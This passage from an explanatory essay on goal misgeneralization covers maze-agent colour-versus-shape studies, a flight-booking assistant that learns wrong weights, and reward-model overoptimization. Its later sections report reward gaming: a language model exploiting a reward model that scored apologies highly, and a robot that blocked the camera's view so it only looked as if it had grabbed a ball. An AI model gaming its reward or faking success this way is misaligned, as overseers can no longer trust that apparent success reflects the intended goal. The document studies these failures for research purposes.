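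It calls a game level "distinguishing" if a policy that is best for the proxy goal can do badly on the true goal, and "non-distinguishing" if every such policy is also best for the true goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that is best for the proxy goal gets the best possible true-goal score on every non-distinguishing level and falls at most 1 short of it on each distinguishing level, so on average it falls at most α short. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average score, it can stop at this one whenever α is at most ε.

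Choosing a label for a photograph from a list is in effect a game level that ends after one move. In the standard Waterbirds training set, labelling by the background alone gets 95% of the labels right. The proof shows only that a wrong goal is possible, because it doesn't model which goals are easier to learn.

The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the policy's score. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε loses at most ε under any distribution of levels, so it can't do badly by following the proxy. Group DRO is based on a similar idea, but regret has the advantage of ignoring levels on which no policy could score well.

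In three maze games, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels were rare. In two of the games, including a version of Keys and Chests, the problem lasted until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a piece of cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. The most flexible adversary prevented goal misgeneralization at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when it had the exact best score for each level.

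The same adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts. Agents rarely reached a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were misleading. This difficulty hardly arises for a classifier, because the best possible score on a correctly labelled photograph is always 1. Like research on spurious correlations, the work assumes reliable feedback on the rare cases where the two goals differ, but for an agent the best possible score can also be hard to know.

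### Yellow, or bright in the green channel

Some experiments with agents are almost classification tests. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent learned to reach a yellow line, then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This conflict between color and shape is much like the one between texture and shape in a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents made this choice. They first noticed that the original game shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20%. The original test therefore had the same flaw as a conflict item that is hard to see. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

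The explanation seems to be how computers store color. An image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green grid. A yellow gem shows up there too, but a red line does not. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed.

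So "the agent seeks things that are bright in the green channel" fits many of these agents better than "the agent seeks yellow things," which was probably the wrong description. An image classifier might learn this kind of rule too. But the rule doesn't explain everything, since on black backgrounds an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

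Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured ability separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while a randomly acting agent took about 96. Most agents were quick whichever object they chose, so incompetence didn't explain their unusual choices. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line, so a conclusion drawn from one trained agent may not hold for another.

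*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a more recent maze study, found that shape mattered more than color. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach either a single object, such as a red cross, or objects one after another, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict the agent's choice, as a reward model does with two responses. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B classifiers showed much the same pattern.

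Brown and Young also model how training produces these preferences. If we ignore confusion between features and start every value at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross the following share of the red cross's value:

h² / (h² + c²),

where h is how readily the network learns shape and c is how readily it learns color. A red ring gets the rest. If h is twice c, the shares are 80% and 20%. In the experiments, agents trained on a second object also kept some of the preferences they had learned from the first. Each agent came from a single random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, although the general patterns come from many agents.

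### A travel assistant scored on accuracy

Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example makes it hard to say where a classifier ends and an agent begins. An assistant learns which flights a user called Alice likes from her past choices. It scores each flight as

w_cost × cost + w_stops × stops + w_night × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights.

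The training data consists of two choices. Alice first took a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. She then took a nonstop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7. A set of weights reproduces both choices if it meets three conditions:

- 3 × w_cost ≥ w_stops
- w_night ≥ w_cost + w_stops
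- w_cost + w_night ≥ w_stops

The assistant has 100% accuracy in training with Alice's weights, but also with [1, −5, 2], which favor expensive night flights. In both lists the chosen flight was the only one without a stop, so a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices.

Now suppose all the available flights are nonstop.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
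|---|---|---|
| Cost 5, day | −5 | 5 |
| Cost 7, day | −7 | 7 |
| Cost 9, night | −12 | 11 |

The learned weights reverse Alice's order, and the assistant books the worst flight. The same happens with the test flights in Shah and colleagues' example.

The assistant has the form of a classifier. It receives a list of flights, outputs the position of one, and learns from correct answers. Its choice has no effect on the next list. But it contains an explicit reward function and searches the options for the one that scores highest. This seems to satisfy even the strict view that a goal requires an internal search, although the search covers only a few flights. The trivial reward R_f is not a problem here, because the only candidate goals are weights on three known features.

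The assistant also meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that a model be capable of the intended task. They assume that quick tuning can change the weights directly, so tuning could have made the assistant choose the flight Alice wanted. Tuning could not make it choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for daytime legs.

The example also shows that the limit on a classifier's loss comes from how we score it. Accuracy on this list is 0 whether the assistant picks the second-best flight or the worst. If we add a night flight costing 100, the learned weights select it, and Alice's loss is much greater while accuracy stays at 0. If someone acts on a wrong choice from a list, it can be as harmful as the worst item on it.

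### When another system optimizes the classifier

The GENIES tests gave reward models fixed pairs of responses to compare. But when developers use a reward model to train a language model, the language model keeps producing new responses and shifts toward the ones that score well.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest score to a kind of response that makes up one in 1,000 of a language model's ordinary outputs. This would barely affect its accuracy on ordinary responses. But if we generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a flawed one is

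1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That chance is 0.1% for one response, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The reward model follows the same rule throughout, but selecting from more responses makes its rare mistake common.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model in training kept exploiting this until the training collapsed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says a reward model has to remain reliable in the parts of the output space "that optimization will actively seek out". An accuracy score on existing comparisons gives little evidence that the reward model is reliable there.

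The language model in such a case has not necessarily misgeneralized. It did what its training rewarded, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. But the reward model may have misgeneralized, if its training labels were correct and it still learned a proxy. That proxy then becomes the language model's objective, so a rule about inputs, such as "longer responses are better", becomes a rule about what to produce, which is much closer to "move right".

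Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original language model. When they picked the best of n responses, the true score followed

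R = d(A − B × d),

where A and B are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d = A/(2B) and then falls, even though the responses still score better and better on the smaller reward model.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the improvement in true reward is at most roughly proportional to

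√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If the data is the limiting factor, doubling the possible improvement takes about the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for example a trillion instead of 1,000. The formula closely fitted their experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Developers can also try to remove the proxies from the reward model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the model's internal features into two parts and let only one determine the score. They train the other part to contain nothing that predicts people's preferences. They report that the model becomes less sensitive to length and flattery, without their having to name these proxies in advance. It isn't obvious why the method should separate proxies from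 good features, since both can predict the training labels. Yang and colleagues also penalize the scoring part for keeping more information than it needs, which may be what helps.

The same division between a scorer and an optimizer can exist inside one agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. The agent carries out the plan with the highest total score. Better predictions would normally reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, they could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

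A biased reward model that only labels a fixed set of outcomes makes the same number of mistakes however good the transition model is. The harm grows when a planner can find and reach the outcomes the reward model overrates. Ngo and colleagues describe a robot trained on human feedback to grab a ball. It learned instead to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if it had grabbed the ball.

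There is some evidence against a simple link between ability and harm. When Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger one didn't exploit it more. For both, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. But they compared only two sizes, on tasks that required a single response to a prompt, so the result provides little evidence about agents that plan over many steps.
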